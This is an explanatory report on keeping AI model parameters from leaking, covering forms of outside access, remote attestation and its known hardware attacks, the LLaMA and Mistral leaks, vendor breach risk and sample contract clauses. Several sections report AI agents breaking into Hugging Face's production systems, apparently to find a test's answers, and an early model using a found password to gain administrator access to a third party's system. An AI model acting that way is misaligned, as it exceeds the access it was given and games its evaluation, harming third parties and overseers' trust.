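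Monitoring is useful against parameter extraction because the known attacks use unusual queries. An attacker might send the same one-word question 25,000 times with a different bias each time, which few honest customers would do. Distillation is harder to spot because a well-run campaign asks questions like those of real customers. Carlini and colleagues note that published detection methods have a poor record against attackers who know about them, and Zhao and colleagues describe a general trade-off between protecting a model and maintaining the quality of the service.

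Distillers are also hard to detect reliably because they are rare. Suppose 20 of Larkfield's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 90% of those accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag 18 distillers and about 1,000 honest customers, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be correct. If Larkfield closed every flagged account, it would lose those customers and still miss two distillers.

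Alarms like these are better used as a reason to investigate. Larkfield can check whether flagged accounts share a payment card, a network address or a timetable, which honest customers rarely do by chance. It can then lower their quotas and ask what they are using the model for. Closing an account under the terms of service makes sense once several signs point to misuse. But the student keeps what it has already learned, so a detector that takes three months to notice a one-day campaign protects very little.

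## Choosing how outside parties get access to a model

Quotas and limits on answers work only while the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and some outside parties need to run it elsewhere. A cloud provider must have the model's parameters on its machines to run it, and if a carmaker wants its voice assistant to work in a tunnel without a connection, the parameters have to be stored in the car. Each arrangement gives another organisation parameters that it could copy or lose to an intruder. The developer therefore has to decide how much to hand over before it negotiates anything else.

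### Who asks and what they need

Larkfield, the invented developer, deals with six kinds of outside party.

| Outside party | Its task | Access that usually suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Run the model for Larkfield's customers | Encrypted files on the host's machines, readable only while the model runs |
| Early customer | Try an unreleased model in its own product | Queries |
| Evaluator | Test for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Queries with safeguards switched off, sometimes a managed cloud account |
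| Data-labelling firm | Write and grade sample answers | Queries through a grading page |
| Reseller | Sell the model's answers to its own customers | Queries, with a separate identifier for each customer |
| Device maker | Run a model without an internet connection | An encrypted file of a small model |

Only the cloud host and the device maker need a file of the model's parameters, but others will ask for one. An early customer may want the model on its own servers because its lawyers won't let customer records leave the building. Larkfield can often address this concern about data by promising not to keep the customer's questions, or by running the model in the customer's country.

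Evaluators have a better case for being given more than query access. To find out what a thief could do with the model, an evaluator has to retrain it, which queries don't allow. Larkfield could retrain the model itself and let the evaluator query the retrained model, but then the evaluator has to trust that Larkfield did it properly, and an outside test is supposed to remove the need for that trust. It is better to let the evaluator start the retraining in an account that doesn't let the evaluator download the model.

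Data-labelling firms never need a model's parameters, but they learn a lot about unreleased models because they see the models' answers, the grading instructions and often the project's internal name.

### Five forms of access

The main difference between forms of access is how much the recipient could copy.

| Form | What the recipient could copy | What happens when Larkfield ends the arrangement |
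|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Answers | Access stops at once |
| Managed cloud account | Answers, measurements and whatever else the account's permissions allow | Access stops at once, but exported results remain |
| Sealed installation on the recipient's hardware | Answers, and the whole model if the seal fails | The installation can stop working, but a copy taken earlier keeps working |
| Encrypted file inside a product | The whole model, if any buyer gets at the key or reads the running model | Products already sold usually keep the file |
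| Plain file | The whole model, immediately | The recipient promises to delete it, and Larkfield can't verify that |

In a managed cloud account, Larkfield rents the machines, keeps the administrator's rights and lets the recipient run an approved set of programs alongside the model. Besides querying the model, the recipient can, for example, train a variant or measure what happens inside it, while the parameter file stays where Larkfield can log every read. The protection depends on the permissions, and one wrong setting can let the recipient copy the file.

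With the sealed installation and every option below it, the recipient holds the whole file, though part of it may be encrypted. Larkfield can no longer see attempts to open it. The recipient can take as long as it likes and try again with methods invented later.

The table ranks types of access by the risk of copying, not by the harm that misuse could cause. An evaluator's account that gives access to a powerful model without its safeguards could let an attacker do more harm than the file of a small model that runs on a phone. Larkfield should protect such an account more strictly than an ordinary customer's, even though both allow only queries.

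### The least that serves the purpose

A workable rule is for Larkfield to start with query access and move down the table only when the recipient can name a task that can't be done with the current form of access. Larkfield would also hand over a model as a plain file, or as an encrypted file the recipient could plausibly open, only if it could accept that model being published.

Suppose a hospital wants to use the model on patient records and asks for the parameter file. Query access would send the records outside the hospital, which its rules forbid. A managed account in a data centre approved by the hospital would also send them outside, but would keep them under the hospital's legal control, which is enough for many hospitals. If this hospital still refuses, the next option is a sealed installation. Before agreeing to that, Larkfield applies the second part of the rule and offers a smaller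 model, because summarising records probably doesn't need a trillion parameters.

To apply the first part of the rule, someone has to test the claim that a task fails with queries. An engineer can usually settle this by trying the task for an afternoon. Sales staff are poor judges because they want the customer to sign. Larkfield should also write an end date into every grant of access, because an early customer needs early access only until the model is public.

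The second part is strict, and Larkfield has to make an exception for cloud hosts. Unless it builds its own data centres, its best model will sit on another company's machines. It can at least use few hosts and choose companies that guard their buildings and have a lot to lose.

### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Researchers in universities, government, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access. Meta decided case by case, and approved applicants downloaded the models as plain files. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and recipients could not transfer it.

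On 3 March somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan to a copy on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. Another person then proposed adding the link to Meta's download instructions on GitHub. The four models together have about 117 billion parameters, which take up 235 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so a home connection of 100 megabits per second could download all of them in a little over five hours. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that ran a compressed version of the smallest model on a laptop.

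Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get round the approval process and that it would continue to share models with researchers. It also sent copyright notices, including one against a program on GitHub that downloaded the files. The program's author wanted to contest the notice, arguing that a model's parameters may not be subject to copyright, a question no court had settled. The notices made LLaMA slightly harder to find on well-known websites but had little effect on BitTorrent, where thousands of people had copies on their own computers. In June two American senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive to criticise how little the company had done to prevent the leak.

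Nobody has publicly established who leaked the files. With so many recipients, they could have leaked even if Meta had approved each person carefully. If a developer approves 1,000 people and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the file on, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access.

LLaMA shows why the second part of the rule matters. Many of the researchers needed the parameters because they studied how models work inside or how to retrain them, which they could not have done through queries. Meta could also tolerate the leak. In July 2023 it published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most commercial uses. For a company that willing to publish, handing out a plain file was defensible, though the approval process kept the parameters from the public for only a week. A company that could not accept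 publication would have had no remedy once the file leaked.

### The leaked Mistral model

A model from Mistral, a French developer, leaked through a much smaller group of people with access. In late January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded the 70-billion-parameter language model to Hugging Face without saying who had made it. The files were compressed, and the largest used about 5 bits per parameter, or roughly 44 gigabytes in total.

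People who tried the model soon suspected that it came from Mistral. It used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and its answers closely resembled those of Mistral Medium, which the company only let people query. Similar answers alone would have been weak evidence, because somebody could have trained the model on Mistral Medium's output.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, settled the matter on 31 January. He wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built it by retraining Llama 2, he added, in order to start working quickly with a few customers. He did not explain the watermark or name the customer. If each customer's copy carried its own mark, a single look at the leaked file would have told Mistral which customer to call. (Methods for tracing a leaked model belong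 to the response to a leak.)

Mistral did not try to have the files removed. This was sensible, since takedown requests had achieved little after LLaMA leaked, and other users had already copied the files and begun converting them back to 16 bits for further training. Mensch commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting the company, and he promised in a post on X that better models would come soon.

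The watermark didn't deter the employee, who may not have known about it. It was useful only after the leak, and it could not bring the model back. Two earlier decisions limited the damage. Mistral had given its customers a model that it expected to replace, and it had built that model from Llama 2, so the model was already partly public. Giving customers only query access would have prevented this leak, but some of them choose Mistral because they can run its models on their own machines. A developer that competes by offering this needs to assume that some of its files will leak.

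### Sealed installations and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment is a compromise between allowing outside parties only to query a model and giving them its parameters in an unencrypted file. It is an area of a processor that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read, and the processor encrypts whatever the program inside it writes to memory. Large models run mostly on graphics processors, so the graphics processors also need a protected mode.

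The developer still has to check that the remote machine has this protection and is running the right program. The procedure for this is called remote attestation. If Larkfield agrees to a sealed installation at the hospital, attestation works as follows.

1. Larkfield sends the hospital an encrypted model file and keeps the key.
2. The hospital's processor loads the serving program into its protected area and computes a hash of it.
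3. Larkfield sends the processor a random number. The processor signs this number and the hash with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
4. Larkfield checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the program it approved. The random number proves that the hospital isn't replaying an old reply.
5. If everything matches, Larkfield sends the key for the model over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

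The encryption protects the stored file as it does on Larkfield's own machines, and a serving program that has been changed does not receive the key. Larkfield can also require a new attestation every week, which lets it end the arrangement by refusing to renew.

The hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If Larkfield approves a version with a forgotten debugging function that prints parameters, the attestation will succeed and the function will print them. The limits on answers still apply, because the hospital can ask as many questions as its hardware can handle, and Larkfield may not see the questions.

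Physical access is a more serious problem. In the autumn of 2025, university researchers published three attacks (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) that defeated the protected modes of Intel or AMD server processors. The researchers had physical access to the servers and used equipment that cost about $50 to $1,000. The TEE.fail team also extracted attestation keys and reported that such keys could undermine the protection that Nvidia's graphics processors offer for AI models. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to stop such attacks.

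A recipient willing to tamper with its own server may therefore be able to read the model, so a sealed installation there is safe only to the extent that the recipient is honest or under observation. Somebody with a stolen attestation key may also be able to make an ordinary computer pass for a protected one, and the developer would then send the model's key to a machine with no protection. Larkfield can reduce the risk from stolen keys by accepting attestations only from individual machines whose location it knows. It can't do much about a recipient tampering with its own server, and a software update is unlikely to help, because the makers never intended the hardware to withstand attacks by its owner.

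Sealed installations are still worth having at a cloud host. An intruder who comes in over the network can't attach a device to a server, and an employee of the host would have to get past guards, cameras and colleagues to do so. At a customer's own site, a sealed installation protects against stolen disks and curious administrators but gives little protection against the customer. Larkfield should therefore ask whether it could accept the parameters being published, as it would if it gave the customer a plain file.

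### Models inside products

A model in a phone, a car or a camera has to work for years in the buyer's possession. The device must decrypt the model each time it starts, so it has to contain the key or some means of using it. Good designs keep the key in a separate security chip. The processor must still be able to read the model while running it, and a determined owner can attack it there.

Many products that put a model on users' devices protect it weakly or not at all. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun and colleagues examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese stores. Of the apps that contained machine-learning models, 41% didn't protect them. The team also used fairly simple techniques to extract models from 66% of the apps that had some protection. These were small models for tasks such as recognising faces, and the percentages are out of date because phone makers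 have since improved their hardware. But the difficulty the team identified remains, because an app has to decrypt its model on somebody else's device.

The number of buyers makes matters worse. Suppose Larkfield's device maker sells 5 million units, and only 1 buyer in a million is both able and willing to extract the model. The chance that at least one does is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{5{,}000{,}000} \approx 99.3\%$$

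Giving every device its own key stops a buyer from publishing one key that opens everyone's file. But all the keys unlock the same parameters, so a buyer who has decrypted the model can publish the parameters instead.

Larkfield should therefore put only a small model in the product. A model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 1.5 gigabytes, fits on a phone and can handle simple commands. The device can send harder requests to Larkfield's servers whenever it has a connection, so the large model never leaves those servers. Even if Larkfield distils the small model from the large one, a thief who extracts the small model gets none of the large one's parameters.

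### Claude Mythos Preview and the vendors around it

Even query access can reach people who shouldn't have it, as Anthropic discovered in April 2026. It had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and limited access to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* names Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among them.

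A few outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement, according to a Bloomberg report of 21 April. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased models. They showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to the technology site The Next Web, and one person involved apparently worked for an Anthropic contractor. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) adds that the group had used the model regularly since that day, though not for cybersecurity.

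Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* gives the fullest account of the incident. The contractor's employee already had some access to Anthropic's services. The group then guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's names for earlier models, which the group reportedly knew from data stolen from another company, Mercor. It asked the model only for harmless things, such as simple websites, to avoid attention.

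Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It confirmed a breach, which Fortune (2026) reported on 2 April. The extent is unclear. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the hacking gang Lapsus$ claimed to have taken hundreds of gigabytes, while Tom's Hardware mentions an alleged 4 terabytes. Reports that the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects are unconfirmed, according to Fortune. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

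The intruders reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Such a library handles the keys to many services, which makes it a valuable target. In March, someone had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM that exposed its users' credentials. According to The Record, that attack was reportedly the work of a different group, TeamPCP. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected organisations, but an AI system wrote that summary, so the number needs independent confirmation.

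If these accounts are right, a flaw in a free software package contributed, by way of two companies, to strangers using one of the most restricted models. The link between Mercor's data and the guess about the location is the weakest part of the story because it rests on unnamed sources. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning the accounts and systems in which an outside firm works on its models. It had found no sign that the access extended to its own systems.

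The group obtained use of the model, and nobody reported a theft of parameters. Tom's Hardware writes that the breach may have exposed several of Anthropic's models, but it describes only people sending questions to them. Because the vendor could only query the models, Anthropic could end the breach by closing accounts. If the vendor had held an unencrypted copy of the parameters, the same contractor's employee could have put Mythos on BitTorrent.

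The form of access did not limit misuse, however. The group could have asked Mythos to find flaws in a bank's software, and the answers would have remained useful after Anthropic closed the accounts. The access controls failed to restrict each person to the right models. A contractor's account should open only the models the contractor is currently working on, so that someone who correctly guesses another model's location is still refused access. An unreleased model also has few legitimate users, which makes an unauthorized user easy to notice, yet the group apparently used Mythos from the day it was announced until a journalist asked Anthropic about it.

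### What the Hugging Face breach exposed

A company that stores a private model on a hosting platform has given the platform a plain file, even if only the company's staff can see the model's page. Thousands of companies do this with Hugging Face. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems and stayed for about two and a half days.

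Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials. The company had not yet established whether the agents had reached customers' data. Its later reconstruction, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The names and files of these datasets suggested a connection with the test that the agents were trying to pass. The agents also read some records of searches.

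The intrusion went further inside Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, accessed production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they also reached an internal database and a stored secret containing 136 keys. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other attempts to reach credentials and keys.

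Private models were apparently not among the material. Hugging Face doesn't mention them separately, but it found that the agents had accessed no customer content beyond the five datasets, and a customer's private model is customer content. It also found no effect on other "customer-facing models". Dubach points out that such findings cover only the records that investigators examined, and that finding no bulk copying in those records doesn't prove that nothing else was taken. The finding is still fairly strong, because Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs and could compare them with its own.

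The agents seem to have been looking for the answers to a test. An intruder with the same access who was after parameters would have searched elsewhere in the same systems, and it is unclear whether the controls would have stopped them. A developer that uses a platform only for storage can avoid relying on those controls by encrypting the model before uploading it and keeping the key, but it then can't use the platform's tools for running and displaying models. A developer that needs those tools should upload only models it could accept being made public.

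### Ten vendors and a shared supplier

Larkfield might judge each vendor acceptable and still have too many of them. Suppose it works with ten, and each has a 3% chance of a breach in a given year. The figure is an assumption, and probably a mild one for small firms. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%$$

With twenty vendors it would be 46%.

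Mercor's breach shows why vendors' breaches are probably not independent. Vendors use the same cloud providers, login services and free software, so a single fault can expose several of them in the same week. Suppose all ten vendors use a supplier whose failure would expose them all, and that such a failure accounts for 1 percentage point of each vendor's 3% risk.

| Arrangement | At least one vendor breached in a year | All vendors breached in the same year |
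|---|---|---|
| Ten independent vendors, 3% each | 26% | Practically zero |
| Ten vendors, 2% each from their own faults and 1% from a shared supplier | 19% | 1% |
| Ten independent vendors, 1% each | 10% | Practically zero |
| Three independent vendors, 3% each | 9% | 0.003% |

The shared supplier lowers the chance of at least one breach from 26% to 19%, much as Larkfield's shared release templates lowered the chance of a leak. This is an improvement if all ten vendors hold the same parameter file.

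In practice the supplier is more likely to increase the risk. Larkfield probably estimated the 3% by looking at each vendor, without knowing about the supplier. If so, the supplier's 1% is an additional risk and the total rises to 27%. Simultaneous breaches also let an intruder combine information from different vendors. The outsiders who used Mythos reportedly did something like this, with names from Mercor's data and access from another contractor. Larkfield can ask each vendor which suppliers could reach its material and look for suppliers that recur, though a vendor may not know every package inside its own software. Duties that pass from vendor to supplier belong in the contract. Security certificates can support a vendor's answers but don't show which suppliers it shares with the other nine.

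Dropping vendors is often easier than making them safer. The table shows that going from ten vendors to three reduces the risk slightly more than making each of the ten three times as safe, which would be expensive and depend on the vendors' cooperation.

To judge the risk from a breach, Larkfield also needs to know what each vendor holds. If eight of the ten have only query access, a breach at one of them can still do harm by exposing answers, credentials and project names. Only the other two have the file, and the chance that an intruder gets into at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.97², or about 6%.

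## Writing security requirements into contracts

Two of Larkfield's ten vendors hold the model's parameter file on machines that Larkfield doesn't run, so Larkfield has to rely on their promises. Suppose one is a small hosting company that runs the main model for customers in one region and charges $2 million a year.

A contract binds only Larkfield and the host. If the host breaks it, Larkfield can sue for damages, but it has to prove the breach, the loss, and that the breach caused the loss. It can also ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. The contract has some value even if nothing goes wrong, because American trade-secret law protects information only if its owner took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, and signed confidentiality terms are standard evidence of that. Courts also consider what the owner did in practice, so a strict contract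 that Larkfield never enforced would be weaker evidence.

ENISA advises writing security into contracts with suppliers and reviewing their services. This advice is sound but too general to draft clauses from. The sample clauses below are invented, and a lawyer would have to adapt them to the law that governs the contract.

### The material, the controls and the people

The first clause defines what the contract protects.

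The clause "The Vendor shall keep the Model confidential" is weak because it doesn't define what the Model includes. A stronger contract defines the protected material: "Covered Material means the parameters of the models in Schedule 1, in any form, whole or partial. It includes checkpoints, backups, memory dumps, adapters, decryption keys, and every compressed, fine-tuned or otherwise altered copy, whoever made it."

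Suppose the host makes a 4-bit copy to save memory. Under the weak wording, the host could argue that the copy is a new file because the host made it and its numbers are different. The argument might fail, but Larkfield would have to spend months defeating it. The file that leaked from Mistral's customer was this kind of compressed copy. The definition doesn't cover the model's answers, so Larkfield needs a separate sentence that forbids the host from training other models on them.

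A precise schedule also helps in court, because a list of secrets written before the dispute is more convincing than one that lawyers wrote afterwards. A company suing under the federal trade-secret statute must eventually describe its secrets in detail, although a federal appeals court held in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech* (2025) that it need not do so before the two sides exchange evidence.

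The second clause sets out the protection.

The clause "The Vendor shall maintain reasonable security" is weak. A stronger version is "The Vendor shall encrypt stored Covered Material with keys that Larkfield controls, require two people to approve any export, keep outgoing traffic below the rate in Schedule 2, and block all network addresses not listed in that schedule. It shall test the block from inside each machine before loading Covered Material. These duties are minimums and add to a general duty of reasonable security."

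Under the weak wording, nobody knows what "reasonable" means until after a leak, when each side hires an expert. A host that does what most hosts do has a good chance of winning the dispute. The stronger wording puts the host in breach as soon as it switches off a required control, so Larkfield can act before anyone has taken the file. The last sentence is necessary because a fixed list goes out of date, and without that sentence a host could claim that it owed nothing beyond the list.

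The stronger clause requires a test because an instruction alone can fail. Anthropic reported an example in its October 2026 share prospectus, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet despite instructions to disable web access. In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to a third party's system. The reports mention no loss of parameters, but a thief would also need an open connection of that kind to take them.

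After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the law firm Foley Hoag recommended on Mondaq that contracts also cover adversarial testing, containment, a shutdown mechanism, and human approval for privileged actions. These terms are mainly meant to protect others from the model, though containment also keeps its parameters from getting out.

Next come the places and the people.

This clause is weak: "The Vendor shall keep Covered Material in secure facilities and limit access to authorised personnel." A stronger version is: "The Vendor shall keep Covered Material only on the machines in Schedule 3 and give access only to the people in Schedule 4, whose identity it has checked in person. The Vendor shall obtain Larkfield's written consent before adding a machine, a building or a person, and shall end a person's access within four hours of that person changing jobs."

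The weak version lets the host authorise anyone it likes and move the file to a country whose government can demand a copy. The identity check guards against people who get a job under a false identity to reach proprietary information, a risk Anthropic warned its investors about, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This may be easier to do at a vendor with less thorough hiring checks. Larkfield should not restrict the list by citizenship without legal advice, because American law limits employers' ability to choose staff that way.

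Confidentiality terms for individuals also need an exception for whistleblowers. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the main federal statute, an employer must tell employees and individual contractors that they may disclose secrets in confidence to the authorities to report a suspected crime. An employer that omits this notice can't recover extra damages or lawyers' fees from them under the Act.

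### The vendor's own suppliers

A flow-down clause obliges a supplier to impose the same duties on its own suppliers.

> Weak: "The Vendor may use subcontractors and remains responsible for their work."
>
> Stronger: "No subcontractor may hold or access Covered Material without Larkfield's written consent. The Vendor shall first bind the subcontractor in writing to every security duty in this contract and give Larkfield the right to enforce those duties directly. The Vendor shall also list every supplier whose failure could expose Covered Material."

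Under the weak clause, Larkfield has no contract with the subcontractor. If the subcontractor loses the file, Larkfield can sue only the host for breach of contract, and a small host may go bankrupt. The right of direct enforcement lets Larkfield sue the subcontractor as well. The list of suppliers helps Larkfield find any supplier that several of its ten vendors share.

Flow-down requirements don't bind the developers of open-source software, who haven't signed a contract and whose licences normally disclaim all liability. The attack on Mercor came through one such package, LiteLLM. The clause should therefore make the host responsible for checking each new version of open-source software before using it near the model. This would catch some malicious updates, though a careful attacker can hide one from an ordinary review.

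### Logs, inspections and notice

The clause "The Vendor shall keep appropriate access records" is weak. A stronger version is "For each read of Covered Material, the Vendor shall record the person or program, the time, the file, the number of bytes and the destination. It shall send each record to Larkfield within five minutes and keep its own copy for four years."

An intruder who controls the host's systems can erase records there but not the copies already at Larkfield. Larkfield can also monitor the records itself and notice when a program that normally reads the model once a week reads it six times in a night. The four years leave a margin over the federal trade-secret statute's three-year limit for suing, which runs from when the owner discovered the theft or should have. To protect customers' privacy, the records should leave out the questions people ask the model.

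The audit clause gives Larkfield a right to look for itself.

The clause "The Vendor shall provide its current security certificate on request" is weak. A stronger version is "Larkfield, or an assessor it chooses, may inspect the machines, records and staff that handle Covered Material once a year on ten days' notice, and within 24 hours of any incident. If the Vendor does not correct a serious fault within 14 days, Larkfield may remove Covered Material and end the contract without a fee."

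A certificate may cover a different building or an earlier year. The right to leave without a fee matters more than the inspection, because Larkfield could otherwise find a serious fault and still have to pay for the rest of the term. Large hosts often refuse customer inspections because an inspector might see other customers' data. An independent assessor whom both sides accept is a reasonable compromise if the assessor may report faults to Larkfield without the host's permission.

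The notice clause depends mainly on what starts the clock.

A weak clause reads, "The Vendor shall promptly notify Larkfield of any confirmed breach of Covered Material." A stronger clause reads, "The Vendor shall telephone the number in Schedule 5 within 12 hours after any employee has reason to suspect unauthorised access to Covered Material, or to a system that can reach it, and shall report what it knows. It shall not wait to establish the cause or who was responsible. It shall then report daily, preserve all evidence and cooperate with Larkfield's investigation."

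The word "confirmed" in a notification clause can delay a warning by weeks. Fireworks AI acknowledged access to some customers' incomplete weights 34 days after it first discovered an intrusion. Its contracts may have required earlier private warnings, but the weak clause would have permitted the whole delay. Identifying who is responsible also takes time. According to Mondaq's timeline, Hugging Face detected an intrusion around 13 or 14 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

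Larkfield can use its network limits to choose the notice period. An intruder hiding within its 64-megabit cap needs about 70 hours to move a terabyte. If the host has the same cap and notices the transfer as it begins, a notice sent at a 72-hour deadline would arrive just after the transfer ended. With a 12-hour deadline, the intruder would have about a sixth of the file when the notice arrived. The period must also be short enough for Larkfield to meet its own reporting deadlines.

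### The end of the contract

A weak termination clause reads, "On termination, the Vendor shall return or destroy all confidential information." A stronger one reads, "Within seven days of termination, or within 24 hours of Larkfield's demand, the Vendor shall delete every copy of Covered Material, including backups, and destroy its keys. An officer shall sign a list of the copies and machines. The duty of confidentiality lasts as long as the Covered Material remains secret. If a court orders the Vendor to keep a copy, the Vendor shall tell Larkfield, encrypt the copy and use it only to comply with the order."

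Hosts often leave backups out of their deletion routines because removing one file from a backup is tedious. To produce the signed list, someone has to look for the backups, and Larkfield has a further claim if the list is false, but the list doesn't prove deletion. If Larkfield has held the only key throughout, it can destroy the key and worry less about the encrypted backups, though an unencrypted copy would still be usable.

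Many confidentiality agreements expire after two to five years, which is a bad default for parameters. Some American courts have held that information loses its trade-secret protection when the recipient's duty to keep it confidential ends. Parameters shared under a standard agreement could therefore lose that protection while they are still valuable.

The sentence about court orders is needed because a vendor can't obey both a court order to preserve data and a deletion clause that makes no exception for such orders. In May 2025, for example, a federal court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete.

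### A liability cap of one year's fees

Suppliers commonly cap their liability at one year's fees, and the host's standard contract could easily contain a clause this weak.

A weak liability clause reads, "Neither party is liable for indirect loss. Each party's total liability shall not exceed the fees for the previous twelve months." A stronger one reads, "For a breach of the security duties, the Vendor's liability is limited to $50 million, and is unlimited if the breach is deliberate or grossly negligent. Investigation costs, replacement of affected systems and the fall in the Model's market value count as direct loss. The Vendor shall carry $50 million of insurance covering such a breach."

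Suppose Larkfield spent $500 million training the model, and the host's carelessness puts it on a public website. Under the weak clause, Larkfield recovers at most

$$\frac{\$2\text{ million}}{\$500\text{ million}} = 0.4\%$$

of the training cost. It may recover less, because the host can argue that lost sales are "indirect" and excluded altogether. The training cost isn't the legal measure of the loss either. Larkfield still has its model after the leak, and what it has lost is the advantage of being the only one to have it. That might be worth less than $500 million if a successor is due next month, or more if the model was going to earn several times its cost.

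The cap also affects how careful the host is. Suppose the host could save $300,000 a year by skipping some controls, but skipping them would raise the yearly chance of a leak from 1% to 3%.

| Cap on the host's liability | Maximum share of training cost recovered | Expected yearly cost to the host of the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.4% | $40,000 |
| $50 million | 10% | $1 million |
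| $500 million | 100% | $10 million |

With the $2 million cap, the host profits by skipping the controls, so only its reputation and Larkfield's inspections give it a reason to maintain them. With the $50 million cap, it loses money by skipping them, even if Larkfield could prove the host responsible only half the time. The third row is mostly theoretical, because a 3% yearly risk of a $500 million bill amounts to an expected $15 million a year, more than seven times the host's fee. A sensible host would refuse those terms, and one reckless enough to sign would go bankrupt if the leak happened.

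Insurance makes the middle row more realistic, because the insurer has the money and may inspect the controls before selling the policy. Larkfield needs to read the policy itself. Foley Hoag warns that cyber policies were written with human attackers in mind, and suggests asking whether they exclude or limit losses from AI-driven incidents. Cover for a catastrophic AI incident may not exist. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that the insurance industry as a whole may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" for one.

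The last clause concerns court orders.

> Weak: "The parties shall resolve all disputes by arbitration."
>
> Stronger: "Larkfield may at any time ask a court to order the Vendor to stop using or disclosing Covered Material, hand over copies and preserve evidence. The Vendor accepts that money alone would not remedy a disclosure. If an authority orders the Vendor to disclose Covered Material, the Vendor shall warn Larkfield first unless the law forbids this."

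Appointing arbitrators can take weeks, while a judge can issue a temporary order within days and punish anyone who ignores it. The host's admission that money couldn't repair the harm helps because American courts usually grant an injunction only for such harm, though the judge still decides whether the harm qualifies. The warning about official orders gives Larkfield a chance to contest them.

### People who never signed

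A US injunction generally binds the parties, their staff and agents, and people who knowingly act together with them. A stranger who downloads the leaked file from a public website is in none of these groups and has no contract with Larkfield. Meta had the same problem with LLaMA, whose licence bound only the researchers who had accepted it.

Trade-secret law can apply to some people who have no contract with Larkfield. Under the federal statute, someone who acquires a secret is liable if they know, or have reason to know, that another person obtained it by improper means such as theft or a breach of confidence. The statute also covers some secrets disclosed by accident, if the person learns of the mistake before they have materially changed their position. Someone who downloads a file labelled "leaked Larkfield weights" has reason to know, but someone who finds it a year later under another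 name, inside another company's product, may not. Larkfield can make it harder for hosting sites and companies likely to use the file to claim ignorance by writing to them at once.

Trade secret protection ends when the information becomes generally known. After code for unscrambling DVDs spread across the internet in 1999, a group of film and electronics companies won an injunction against Andrew Bunner, who had republished it. A California appeals court reversed the injunction in 2004 because so many people already had the code that it was probably no longer secret when the trial court issued the order. Parameters posted on BitTorrent could lose protection just as quickly. Whoever leaked them remains liable, but may have no money or be impossible to identify.

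Suing a competitor is difficult even when the leak's source is known. xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining trade secrets through employees hired from xAI. In February 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed the first complaint, but allowed xAI to amend it, because it described what the former employees had done and not misconduct by OpenAI itself. A developer that finds its parameters at a rival would also need evidence of what the rival knew, such as messages or records of the download. An American court may still hear a case against a foreign rival if an act that furthered the theft took place in the United States, but damages may be hard to collect.

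The law is less settled for someone who computes parameters from a model's answers. The federal statute treats reverse engineering as lawful, and an outsider might argue that this covers extraction by queries. However, in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), another federal appeals court held that using a program to collect public insurance quotes on a scale no person could match might be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Larkfield's terms of service should forbid customers to extract parameters, so that it has a contract claim even if a court decides that the statute allows extraction.

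Copyright would be more useful against strangers, because it doesn't depend on secrecy and an infringer is liable even without knowing that the copy was illicit. But it may not cover parameters. American copyright protects original work by a human author, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court confirmed that a picture made entirely by a machine had no copyright. An optimisation program, rather than an engineer, sets the values of a model's parameters. The $500 million that Larkfield spent makes no difference, because the Supreme Court held in a 1991 case about a telephone directory that effort alone doesn't make a work original.

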